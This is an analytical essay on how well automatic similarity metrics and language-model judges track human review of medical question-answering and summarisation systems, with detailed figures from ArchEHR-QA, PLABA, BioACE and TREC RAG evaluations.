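The 28 systems form 378 pairs. The metric that best matches the reviewers on whether answers address the question has a tau of 0.56, so it puts about 295 pairs (78%) in the same order as the reviewers and 83 in the opposite order. Tau is the difference between these two counts divided by the number of pairs, or (295 − 83) ÷ 378. Tossing a coin for each pair would give about 50% agreement and a tau of about zero.

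Two unrelated rankings can also agree by chance. For n systems, the standard deviation of tau between unrelated rankings is √(2(2n + 5) ÷ (9n(n − 1))), or 0.134 for 28 systems. About 95% of the time, chance would give a tau between −0.26 and 0.26, so a value in that range is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

The number of tests also matters. Soni and Demner-Fushman list 18 automatic scores for each system. With three criteria and two human rankings, that allows 108 correlations, and about five would fall outside the chance range even if every metric were useless. A strict correction for this many tests raises the correlation threshold from 0.26 to about 0.47. The study's best results exceed it, but many others don't.

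Even a correlation that meets the threshold is imprecise. For a tau of 0.56, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.35 to 0.71, so the true rate of agreement could be from 68% to 86% of pairs. The study is therefore more useful for showing that a metric carries some information than for choosing between two decent metrics.

### What the metrics count

Six of the metrics compare an answer with another text:

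- **BLEU** measures how many of the answer's words and short phrases also occur in the comparison text, and penalises answers that are too short.
- **ROUGE** also counts shared words, but with more emphasis on how much of the comparison text the answer covers. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest run of words in the same order, allowing gaps.
- **SARI** comes from research on simplifying text. It takes account of a source text as well, and gives credit for keeping, adding and deleting the right words.
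- **BERTScore** uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers. It matches each word with the most similar one in the other text, so different wordings can still score well.
- **AlignScore** uses a model trained to judge whether one text supports the claims in another.
- **MEDCON** extracts medical concepts, such as pneumonia, from both texts and measures how many they share.

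Citation F1, which combines the precision and recall of the citations, ignores the wording of the answer.

A small example shows why matching words is risky. In the antibiotics case, the clinician wrote that "IV antibiotics were initiated to treat the pneumonia". Here are two invented sentences, with their ROUGE-1 scores against those eight words:

| Sentence | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
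| "IV antibiotics were initiated to prevent the pneumonia." | 7 | 88% |
| "She had a lung infection, so doctors gave her antibiotics." | 1 | 11% |

Only the second sentence is true. The gap would be smaller if both were compared with the clinician's full answer, which also mentions a lung infection. BERTScore should score the second sentence more fairly, since "lung infection" and "pneumonia" are close in meaning. But it might barely penalise the first, because "prevent" and "treat" occur in similar contexts.

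The researchers computed the six text scores against two comparison texts. One is the clinician's answer. The other, called the note text here, combines the question with the note sentences that clinicians marked as essential. The note text can be used when nobody has written reference answers, but it does not contain an answer to the question.

### Results for each criterion

The first number in each cell uses the Pyramid ranking and the second uses MACE. The paper gives ranges for use of evidence. A dash marks a combination whose value the paper's text doesn't discuss.

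| Metric | Comparison text | Addresses the question | Uses the evidence | Adds general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.56, 0.52 | – | 0.48, 0.55 |
| ROUGE-1 | Clinician's answer | 0.44, 0.41 | – | – |
| AlignScore | Clinician's answer | 0.39, 0.34 | – | 0.35, 0.40 |
| SARI | Note text | −0.40, −0.43 | 0.55 to 0.66 | −0.45, −0.18 |
| BLEU | Note text | −0.39, −0.38 | 0.31 to 0.44 | – |
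| ROUGE-L | Note text | – | 0.26 to 0.38 | – |
| Citation F1 | Sentence labels | – | 0.33 to 0.39 | – |

BERTScore, computed against the clinician's answer, is the best automatic metric for judging whether systems address the question. It puts 83 pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking. Most of this disagreement probably comes from the metric, because chance errors in the human ranking would misplace only about 17 pairs at the rate Wei and Jia found for similar data.

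System M23 has by far the lowest BERTScore, at 19.1% against 29.3% for the next lowest. If the reviewers also ranked it last, the two rankings agree on all 27 pairs that include M23, but tau would still be about 0.53 without it.

BERTScore also does well on added general knowledge, although it cannot check medical facts. One possible reason is that clinicians' answers sometimes include explanations, so answers from systems that explain more resemble them more closely. For this criterion, reviewers also gave credit for sound additions and rarely marked false ones. A metric could therefore match the human ranking fairly well by tracking how much a system explains, even if it detected no false claims.

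For the same criterion, SARI against the note text has a tau of −0.45 with one human ranking and −0.18 with the other. The second value is within the range of chance. The two human rankings agree least on this criterion, so results that hold for only one of them need particular caution.

### The reward for copying

A high score can indicate a better or worse answer, depending on the comparison text. BERTScore correlates positively with addressing the question when it compares systems' answers with the clinician's, but negatively when it compares them with the note text. Systems whose answers most resembled the note text were generally worse at answering the question.

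In the dataset paper, Soni and Demner-Fushman had already tested a program that answers by copying the note sentences most similar to the question until it reaches the word limit. Its answers averaged 45.0% similarity to the note text, while those from nine versions of language-model systems scored between 28.4% and 33.4%. It scored 30.3% against the clinicians' answers, the second lowest of the ten. Soni and Demner-Fushman attribute its high score against the note text to the metrics' bias towards shared wording.

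SARI against the note text is the metric that best tracks use of evidence, but it would rank a program that just copies sentences near the top. The copying program scored 72.3%, and only two of the 28 systems in the later review scored higher.

Reviewers might do the same, because the rubric requires only that the evidence support at least one assertion, and a copied sentence always meets that requirement. This helps explain why SARI works for this criterion but fails for the criterion of addressing the question, which a copied sentence may not answer.

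SARI's lead over the other note-based scores may be partly due to one system, M23, which has the highest BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, AlignScore and MEDCON against the note text but the lowest SARI. Moving one system from first place to last changes the order of 27 pairs of systems and can change tau by 0.14, which is a large part of the difference between SARI and BLEU. The paper reports each system's automatic scores but not its human ones, so readers can't check how reviewers ranked M23.

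### Why citation scores do worse

Citation F1 has a tau of only 0.33 to 0.39, even though it should be a natural measure of how well an answer uses the evidence. This fits Soni and Demner-Fushman's view that the metric mostly reflects which sentences a system selected rather than what it then wrote.

A sample answer on the competition's website, BioNLP's *ArchEHR-QA 2025*, illustrates the problem. The answer, about the father with the ruptured aneurysm, says his aneurysm "was caused by the rupture" of an aneurysm, which reverses cause and effect. It cites sentences 1, 2 and 8 of the note, and clinicians marked only 1 and 2 as essential. Its precision is therefore 67%, its recall 100% and its F1 80%, higher than any system's average in the review. The website also warns that scoring may ignore sentences without citations, so an uncited false claim may not affect the score.

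Recall tracks the human ranking about as well as F1 does, with a tau of 0.32 to 0.39. Precision has a tau of only 0.11 to 0.16, which could be chance. A system can get high precision by citing only the most obvious sentence. M26, for example, has the fifth-highest precision of the 28 systems, at 66.3%, but cites only 28.5% of the essential sentences. The rubric also doesn't penalise an answer for citing a sentence it didn't need.

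### How DMIS Lab fell from 1st to 19th

BioNLP told teams before the 2025 competition how software would score their answers. The software would measure how similar the answers were to the note text, and the overall score would be the average of this similarity and citation F1.

*DMIS Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Hwang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that ranked first. Several AI agents with different medical roles picked out the essential sentences, and another agent wrote an answer based on them. Instead of submitting that answer, the team kept only the sentence numbers and submitted the patient's question, the clinician's restatement and the selected sentences joined together.

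The organisers built the note text in almost the same way, so with a perfect choice of sentences, the submission would have matched it word for word. Hwang and colleagues say they chose this format because of its score. On the development cases, it averaged 52.9% similarity, compared with 31.7% for a written summary of the same sentences. The patients' questions alone are, on average, longer than the 75-word limit for a whole answer, so if the limit applied to the joined text, many answers would have contained little more than the patient's question.

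Soni and colleagues rescored the teams against the clinicians' answers, with revised sentence labels. DMIS Lab fell from first to last on similarity but only from fourth to eighth on citations, so most of its fall came from the change of comparison text.

Many other teams moved as well:

| Team | Rank with the note text | Rank with clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
| DMIS Lab | 1 | 19 |
| Neural | 2 | 8 |
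| LAILab | 3 | 9 |
| LAMAR | 4 | 1 |
| unibuc-sd | 10 | 3 |
| FK | 13 | 2 |
| UIC | 15 | 5 |

The two overall rankings put 79 of the 276 pairs of teams in opposite orders, which gives a tau of 0.43. Only 18 of those 79 pairs involved DMIS Lab. For similarity alone, 114 pairs were in opposite orders and tau was 0.17, which is within the range expected by chance for 24 teams. The revised labels also changed some teams' ranks. FK, for instance, rose from 12th to 3rd on citations.

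The two similarity scores are more closely related for individual answers. In the dataset paper, Soni and Demner-Fushman found a tau of 0.362 between them across 1,000 answers from ten versions of their own systems. Some cases are easier than others, which may move both scores together. The systems also weren't competing for a high score, whereas some of the entries in the review had been built to resemble the note text. That tuning may have made the note text look worse in the review than it would for ordinary systems.

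Yurt and colleagues report that, for 2026, the organisers switched to comparing written answers with the clinicians' answers. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, the organisers also made choosing the evidence a separate task with its own score. This fits Soni and Demner-Fushman's advice to evaluate the choice of evidence separately from the written answer.

### The problem with averaging metrics

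The competition's similarity score averaged the six text metrics, but the metrics didn't influence the ranking equally. Excluding M23, the systems' AlignScores against the clinicians' answers span 25 percentage points, their BERTScores 13 and their SARI scores only 7. A system can therefore gain or lose the most through AlignScore, although BERTScore matches the reviewers' judgments more closely.

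This decided first place for similarity in the rescored competition. LAMAR beat FK on five of the six metrics, but FK's AlignScore was 47.9% and LAMAR's was 36.9%, so FK had the higher average. The organisers could avoid this by ranking teams separately on each metric, or by rescaling the scores to the same spread before averaging them. They could also give more weight to the metrics that best match human judgment, but they would then have to test the new formula on different answers.

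Teams may also have to develop their systems without seeing the full score. In 2026, the Yale team could not run MEDCON on its own computers because access to the official evaluation environment was restricted, so it used only the other metrics during development.

### The plain-language track

Evidence from a related competition, the plain-language track at TREC, is less encouraging. Systems in this track rewrite medical research abstracts for the public. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers tried to make automatic scoring fair in 2023 by obtaining four different rewrites of each of 400 abstracts, rather than one reference text. Three of the organisers each rewrote all 400, and science writers supplied the fourth version.

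The word-matching scores still correlated poorly with experts' judgments of simplicity and accuracy. SARI was among the worst, although it was designed for simplified text. BERTScore did much better, as it had in the hospital review when compared with judgments of whether answers addressed the question.

In the second round of human evaluation, experts judged six systems, including a prompted language model that the organisers had entered as a baseline:

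| System | BLEU | SARI | Experts' final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLABA_1 (the prompted model) | 29.0 | 35.9 | 94.6 |
| PLABA_4 | 59.5 | 44.1 | 92.6 |
| PLABA_5 | 61.9 | 42.7 | 91.3 |
| BoschAI_2 | 61.4 | 43.8 | 91.3 |
| BeeManc_4 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 91.0 |
| MasonNLP_2 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 88.3 |

The prompted model had the lowest BLEU and SARI scores, but the experts rated it highest. Systems trained further on the organisers' earlier examples tended to score better on the automatic metrics, probably because they had learned to write like the references. Ondov and colleagues note that there are many good ways to rewrite a sentence, and even four references don't cover them all.

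The same metric can also give different results depending on the software. When Ondov and colleagues ran two versions of SARI on 16 submissions, one submission came 10th with the original version and first with the other. A tau measured with one version doesn't necessarily apply to the other, so researchers should report which software they used.

In 2024, the organisers stopped writing references and spent the money on more human evaluation. This let experts judge every system's output for all 400 abstracts, up from 40 the year before. The change gives better information about the systems that entered, but leaves no cheap way to score later ones.

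The plain-language track and the hospital review could both be right about SARI, despite their different results. In the plain-language track, SARI compared rewrites with other people's rewrites, while its best result in the hospital review came from comparing answers with the note text. The two studies also used different criteria. Their results suggest that researchers should retest a metric when they change the task, the comparison text or what they want it to measure.

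BioASQ, a long-running competition on biomedical questions, publishes ROUGE scores next to human ratings of readability, completeness, precision and repetition. Its results page, *Task 14b*, warns that "good ROUGE results do not always imply good manual scores".

### What the results justify

The review supports using BERTScore against clinicians' answers for a first comparison of systems like the 28, on cases like those in ArchEHR-QA. A developer with 20 candidate systems could use it to drop the ones with much lower scores, then have people review the rest. It is a poor way to choose between systems with similar scores. Seven of the 28 systems have BERTScores between 40.2% and 41.0%, and the metric's errors are far too large for such gaps to reliably show which system is better.

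First place is also uncertain. One of the researchers' own baselines, the open model Mixtral with a simple two-step prompt, has the highest BERTScore, ahead of all 24 competition entries, but it shares 10th place on the overall automatic score.

When a metric is used to approve a single answer for a patient, its errors can't cancel out as they can across many answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman report that metrics matched human judgment better for whole systems than for individual answers, but they give no figures for individual answers.

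A different dataset gives some idea of how large the drop might be. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on individual answers to questions about skin problems, wounds and general health. Most questions had at least two reference answers by medical professionals. On the English answers, BERTScore's tau with the experts' overall ratings was between 0.16 and 0.38, depending on the dataset, and ROUGE-1's was between 0.04 and 0.13. Ignoring ties, even a metric with a tau of 0.38 ranks about three in ten pairs of answers in the opposite order to the experts.

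Results also varied with the language. For the skin questions, ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs an answer shares with the reference answer, had a tau of 0.13 in English and 0.33 in Chinese. But the difference may have more to do with the ratings than with the language. The English ratings were for overall quality, while the Chinese rater judged whether answers agreed with the reference answers, which is closer to what ROUGE-2 measures.

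Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest using automatic metrics for screening and keeping expert review for ambiguous or high-risk answers. This is sensible for comparing versions of a system, for instance to check that an update hasn't made it much worse. But the high-risk answers still have to be identified, and a similarity score is a weak tool for that, because the false sentence about preventing pneumonia would probably score among the safest.

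### Stronger models and tuned systems

The 28 systems date from 2025 and varied greatly in quality, which makes them easier to rank. If newer systems all address the question and use the evidence correctly, the remaining differences will be subtler, such as a misleading emphasis or a missing warning. Shared wording is a poor measure of these differences. A strong model may lose points for explaining something better than the clinician did, much as the prompted model lost points in the plain-language track.

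Tuning is another reason to retest. The competition entries in the review had aimed for similarity to the note text, but teams in 2026 had a reason to maximise BERTScore against clinicians' answers. They couldn't see the clinicians' answers to the test cases, but they could imitate the style of the published ones. A system could then score higher by sounding like the clinicians without giving patients better answers, and the tau of 0.56 might no longer hold.

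Researchers could find out by having people judge answers from newer systems on the 47 test cases added for 2026. They would need a fair number of systems, because with ten, chance alone could produce a tau of about 0.5. They could save effort by collecting one label per answer instead of three, which gave nearly the same ranking in the original review. For 20 systems, that would be 940 reviews, or about 63 hours at the four minutes per answer that physicians needed in the study by Bologna and colleagues.

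The test would also be more convincing if the researchers chose the metric beforehand. SARI against the note text stood out after they had tried many combinations, and the best of many results is often partly due to luck.

### The cost of reference answers

BERTScore's best results depend on clinicians writing an answer to every question. Soni and Demner-Fushman argue that this takes much less work than judging every system's answers. Clinicians write only one short answer per case, however many systems enter.

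A rough calculation supports this. If a clinician needs half an hour to read a note excerpt and write a good 75-word answer, 100 answers take 50 hours. Reviewing one system's answers three times each takes about 20 hours at four minutes per review. Writing references would therefore take less time than review for three or more systems, provided that a rough ranking is enough. The half hour is an assumption and excludes restating the questions, labelling the sentences and checking the finished answers.

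Using the note text saves clinicians from writing answers, but they still have to label the sentences. It also gives misleading results on whether an answer addresses the question, so it can't replace the clinicians' answers when testing for that.

Reference answers need as much care as the rubric. If a clinician answers a narrower question than the patient asked, as happened with the question about medication for bile duct sludge, a system that answers the full question will lose points. A second reference answer for some cases would show how much a system's rank depends on one clinician's choices.

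## Language models as reviewers

Similarity metrics measure how closely an answer resembles another text, so giving the wrong reason for a treatment may barely lower an answer's score. Researchers can instead give a language model the same questions that the student reviewers answered, such as whether the note supports the answer's claims. A model that applies a rubric in place of a person is called a language-model judge.

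Soni and Demner-Fushman did not test a language model as a reviewer. They call this an interesting direction for further work and note that results in healthcare are mixed. The evidence therefore comes from related tasks, such as judging record summaries or the citations in answers to health questions.

### What a judge receives and returns

The judge model receives a prompt containing the rubric and the text to assess. For the antibiotics case, the prompt could contain the relative's question, the eight numbered sentences of the note, the system's answer and the definitions of the nine labels. The model would return one label per criterion, for example "Yes, Refutes, Conflicting" for the answer about precautionary antibiotics. Software could then convert these labels into points in the same way as the students' labels.

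Researchers differ in how much they show the model. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave it everything their physician reviewers had seen: the patient's notes, a summary of them, the specialty of the doctor who would read the summary, and the rubric. In *BioACE*, a set of automatic checks for biomedical answers, Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) asked the model whether a sentence in an answer was needed, but showed it only the question and that sentence. The model therefore couldn't detect whether the sentence repeated an earlier one.

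Croxford and colleagues warn that a model judge will be as flawed as a human one if the rubric is unclear. If the rubric has no rule for answers that contain both a supported and a refuted claim, three students may choose different labels and so reveal the gap, but one model run three times may choose the same label each time and hide it. A model given the guidelines' meningitis example could also repeat that example's doubtful "Refutes" label across all 2,800 answers.

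Adding examples to the prompt doesn't always help. The best judge in the study by Croxford and colleagues used five, but *Artificial Authority*, a review of language-model judges in healthcare, notes that examples made GPT-4o and other models worse.

To test a language model as a reviewer, researchers usually compare its labels with clinicians' labels for the same items, or compare the system rankings that the two sets of labels produce. Clinicians disagree with each other, so no model can match all of them. For a fair test, researchers therefore also need to measure how well each clinician matches the others.

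OpenAI compared GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, with physicians. In five of HealthBench's seven themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians better than the average physician did. That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. The task was also easier than applying a general rubric, since the grader only had to decide whether a response met a specific criterion.

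### Labelling sentences and citations in BioACE

Early results were poor. In *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score answers from the BioASQ competition. With a basic prompt, its scores correlated with human scores about as well as word-overlap metrics did, with an average correlation of 0.26 across four criteria. Further training on human scores raised the average to 0.43.

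BioACE tests newer models against MedAESQA's expert labels for 30 systems' answers to 40 health questions. Llama 3.3 was the best model without further training, with an F1 of 76.2% for labelling sentences as required, borderline, unnecessary or inappropriate. Training it on other BioGen answers lowered its F1 to 63.7%. The model without further training scored 76.6% at deciding whether a cited abstract supported a sentence.

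These scores can hide serious gaps, because a model can do well on common labels and fail on rare ones. RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained for the task, scored 75.4% for sentences without ever using the label "inappropriate", which marks content that might harm a patient. Similarly, if two-thirds of citations are supportive, a program that accepts every citation gets an F1 of 80% for detecting support.

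Gupta and colleagues also ranked the 30 systems by the models' labels and by the experts' labels. The table uses Llama 3.3 for the sentence labels. The citation labels come from comparing each sentence with the whole abstract it cites.

| Basis of the ranking | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are required | 0.72 |
| Share of sentences that are unnecessary | 0.63 |
| Share of sentences that are inappropriate | 0.23 |
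| Share of sentences with a supporting citation | 0.85 |
| Share of citations that support their sentence | 0.28 |
| Share of citations that contradict their sentence | 0.21 |

With 30 systems, unrelated rankings would usually give a tau between −0.25 and 0.25, so the results for inappropriate sentences and contradicting citations could be chance. The 0.85 is less impressive than it looks because software can partly reproduce this ranking just by checking which sentences have citations. A sentence without a citation can't have a supporting one. Splitting the sentences and abstracts into single facts before comparing them raised tau for supporting citations to 0.39 and for contradicting ones to 0.31.

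The models did worst at judging correctness. Each model received an answer sentence with a passage from a research abstract and labeled the pair correct or incorrect. The best untrained model, Qwen3-8B, had an F1 of 57.5%, and Llama 3.3 had 38.1%. RoBERTa reached 97.7% after training.

This test is weak evidence of whether models can spot false medical claims. Experts had marked the passages in the "correct" pairs as evidence for the sentence. For the "incorrect" pairs, software picked another passage that shared many words with the question, and no expert checked whether that passage also supported the sentence. Llama 3.3 found only 39% of each type of pair on average. A model that lacked medical knowledge and guessed should score near 50%, so Llama probably applied the labels differently from how the test's designers intended. RoBERTa may have learned to recognise the kind of passage that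 experts select, which wouldn't help it detect a false answer.

### Physicians' scores for clinical summaries

Croxford and colleagues tested language models as judges of clinical summaries. The summaries, also written by language models, covered patients' earlier visits and were meant for the next doctor. Seven physicians had scored them on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, mostly on five-point scales. The researchers used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. They compared the physicians' median scores with the median of seven runs of each judge model.

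OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818. This measure of reliability reaches 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. An evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while physicians needed around ten minutes. On a second task, summarising patients' active diagnoses, the correlation was 0.710.

The version of the measure they used ignores constant differences, so a judge that scored every summary exactly one point too high would still get a perfect 1. This matters because o3-mini's scores typically matched the physicians' or exceeded them by a point. That would hardly affect a comparison between summaries, but it could change which summaries pass at a hospital that accepts only those scoring at least 4.

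Having several copies of the model discuss the scores lowered the correlation to 0.768, although it made the scores less consistently generous. For one summary, the physicians' median score for organisation was 3, and o3-mini working alone also gave 3. In the group version, the copy meant to be harsh and the copy meant to be lenient both gave 5, so the final score was 5.

Croxford and colleagues say that medical question answering needs its own validation. A summary should cover what the doctor needs to know, while an answer has to resolve one person's question, so success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other.

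### False alarms in the Scout study

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a judge of text based on full patient records. The text came from Scout, a Duke Health tool that searches a patient's record and writes cited answers for clinicians. GPT-4.1 used a modified version of VeriFact to split 70 Scout outputs into claims and check each one against the record. It flagged 27 claims as hallucinations and 24 as inaccuracies.

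The researchers then checked every claim for five patients by hand:

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Claims | Supported by the record | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 | 6 |

Nearly two-thirds of the flags were false alarms. Sometimes GPT-4.1 missed evidence that was in the record, even though Scout had cited it correctly. In other cases it treated a fair paraphrase as an error or flagged the omission of something irrelevant. Of the six claims that did lack support, two were true but had inadequate citations. If the same proportion held across all 70 outputs, about 18 of the 51 flagged claims would have been unsupported.

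GPT-4.1 judged 176 of the 187 claims correctly (94%). Approving every claim would have been correct for 181 (97%), so overall accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. GPT-4.1 was still far more useful than approving everything, because it left people only 17 claims to check, including all six unsupported ones.

This makes the judge promising as a first filter, but five patients are too few to show that it rarely misses errors. A hospital should also have people check some of the claims the judge approves, so that they can notice if it begins to miss errors.

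### People and GPT-4o on citation support

The best-documented comparison comes from outside medicine. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST assessors. The RAG track is a competition in which systems answer questions from web pages and cite them. GPT-4o and the assessors judged whether the first cited passage supported each sentence of an answer fully, partially or not at all.

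For 22 of the questions, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. These are the results for 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage:

| Label | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

They chose the same label 56% of the time. Given how often each label occurred, chance would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.33, close to the medical students' 0.35 for whether an answer addressed the question. But when the researchers ranked the 45 competition entries by average score, the two rankings had a tau above 0.79. As with the students' labels, many individual disagreements had little effect on the ranking.

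The researchers also asked another person to label 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed. Among the pairs that assessors had labelled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time, so human labels aren't always better than GPT-4o's. The assessors sometimes overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and may sometimes have relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or chose "partial support" when the passage only shared the sentence's theme.

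That last mistake would be serious in the antibiotics case. Sentence 6 of the note is on the same theme as the claim that antibiotics prevented an infection after the head injury, but it doesn't support that reason for giving them. However, one extra reviewer can't settle which side is more accurate in general.

In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. Its ranking of systems again agreed closely with the assessors' ranking, but scores for individual questions varied more.

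### Why editing a model's labels is not an independent check

For another 14 questions, Thakur and colleagues showed the assessors GPT-4o's label before they chose their own. Agreement rose from 56% to 72%, and kappa from about 0.33 to 0.57. The questions were different, so some of the increase may have come from easier material.

Some of the agreement probably came from the assessors accepting labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A reviewer who sees "full support" next to the claim about preventing infection needs a reason to overrule it. If they are hurried and notice that the note mentions antibiotics, they may accept the label. Their agreement then partly reflects the model's influence, so it can't show that the model was right.

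The assessors still corrected some clear errors. They changed "full support" to "no support" in 6.3% of pairs, close to the 5.9% of pairs where assessors working alone had disagreed with GPT-4o in this way. Disagreements involving partial support became less common, which suggests that the assessors deferred to the model mainly in doubtful cases.

Editing a model's labels can be a sensible way to save time, but the edited labels shouldn't be used to measure the model's accuracy. For that, researchers need people to label a random sample without seeing the model's labels. They could also insert some wrong labels on purpose and count how many the editors correct.

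A second model isn't an independent check either. Llama 3.1 mostly agreed with GPT-4o on the pairs where GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed, with a kappa of up to 0.60. This may be because both models were right or because they shared the same biases.

### Generous judges and missed contradictions

Several of these judges gave higher scores than people did. In the 2025 RAG track, NIST assessors and GPT-4.1 used the same list of essential facts to check which ones appeared in the answers of 20 systems. GPT-4.1 scored all 20 systems higher than the assessors did, by an average of nine percentage points.

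The 2025 BioGen competition had a bigger gap. Gupta and colleagues published citation scores based on experts' labels and on Llama 3.3's labels, but left a detailed comparison for future work. Their published figures for the 17 runs that experts fully assessed make a simple one possible:

| | Experts (median) | Llama 3.3 (median) | Tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that support their sentence | 69% | 94% | 0.75 |
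| Citations that contradict their sentence | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.04 |

Llama 3.3 gave every run a higher support rate than the experts did. For one run, the experts judged 52% of citations supportive and Llama judged 94% supportive. Llama's ranking of the runs still matched the experts' fairly well, and much better than in BioACE's test on the 2024 answers. Some of this agreement comes from four weak runs that came last in both rankings, and tau falls to 0.59 without them.

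For contradictions, the two rankings were essentially unrelated. In the run where the experts found the most contradicting citations, they found 6.5% and Llama found only 0.5%. Contradictions are rare, so chance affects these rankings more, but a judge that finds so few of them can't be trusted to decide whether an answer deserves "Refutes".

By contrast, the judge in the Scout study was too strict, probably because it had to search a long record for evidence, and a claim looks unsupported if the judge misses the relevant note. Judges that received one short passage didn't have to search, but they tended to accept loose matches. Researchers therefore have to measure a judge's errors on the task where they plan to use it, rather than subtract a fixed amount from every judge's scores.

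### Which criterion suits a model judge

Use of evidence seems to be the criterion best suited to a model judge, at least for notes as short as those in ArchEHR-QA. The model has the answer and the whole excerpt, so it doesn't need to search or rely on its own medical knowledge. It should help to have the model check one claim at a time and quote the sentence that supports or refutes it, which a person can verify quickly. Contradictions are the weak point, so before using a judge for this criterion, researchers should test it on plenty of answers like the one about precautionary antibiotics, where nearly every word fits the note but the reason is wrong.

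A language model should also be able to judge whether an answer addresses the question. BioACE's results for required sentences are encouraging, though judging those is a narrower task. The prompt would have to specify whether to judge the answer against the patient's message or the clinician's restatement. It should also tell the model to ignore whether the answer is true, since even the rubric's designers found this hard to do.

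Added general knowledge is the hardest criterion to judge. The judge first has to separate general remarks from claims about the patient, a distinction that was unclear to the students, whose kappa was 0.16. It then has to decide whether the remark is true, which it can't check against the note. If the judge is the same model that wrote the answer, or a similar one, it may make the same factual errors. Clinical guidelines or a textbook would help it check whether a remark is true, but not whether a true remark is misleading for this patient.

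The students' labels are also a weak standard, since for most "Conflicting" labels the other two students chose something else. If a language model disagreed with the students, the model might be wrong, or the students might have known too little medicine to label the claim correctly. Practising clinicians would have to label a set of added claims to show which.

### When the model's labels become the answer key

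In the 2025 BioGen task of finding abstracts that support or contradict a given sentence, the experts' labels covered only ten questions and one run per team. To score all the runs, the organisers had Llama 3.3 label the abstracts and treated its labels as the ground truth.

This makes the evaluation circular. If Llama wrongly labels an abstract about treating pneumonia as support for a sentence about preventing it, a system that makes the same mistake gains a point, and one that correctly rejects the abstract loses a point. Teams that use Llama 3.3 to select their abstracts have an advantage because their systems make errors similar to those in the answer key. The scores therefore partly measure resemblance to Llama and can't reveal Llama's own errors.

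For contradicting abstracts, the experts' labels and Llama's labels ranked the runs differently. The organisers' baseline had the highest precision by the experts' labels, but by Llama's labels it had 3.4% and the best run had 14.1%. The experts' smaller sample could explain some of the difference, but Llama's poor record on contradictions is a good reason to doubt the results based on its labels.

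Model-written material can be a reasonable starting point if people check it. For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), researchers automatically generated questions and answers from hospital notes, then had two physicians review each pair. They judged 92.0% of the answers consistent with the patient's chart. Without this check, scoring systems against the other answers could have marked correct responses wrong. The researchers plan to use the same generator on new notes. They will need to keep checking samples, because the error rate may differ between sets of notes.

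### Testing a current model

All the language models used as judges in these studies are out of date. Even the studies published in 2026 used models such as Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Current models may miss fewer contradictions and raise fewer false alarms, but they will also have to judge better answers, whose errors are harder to see.

The National Library of Medicine's review would be a good test of whether a language model could replace a reviewer. Three students judged each of its 2,800 answers. Researchers could have a current model label the same answers, then compare how well the model and the third student each agree with the other two. If the model agreed with them as well as the third student did, it could plausibly replace one student, though it might still share their mistakes. At the five cents per evaluation that Croxford and colleagues paid, this would cost about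 $140.

The students' labels alone wouldn't show whether the model catches dangerous errors. To find out, physicians who haven't seen the model's labels would have to settle the cases where only one student chose "Refutes" or "Conflicting". They should also review a random sample of the other answers, in case all three students missed something.
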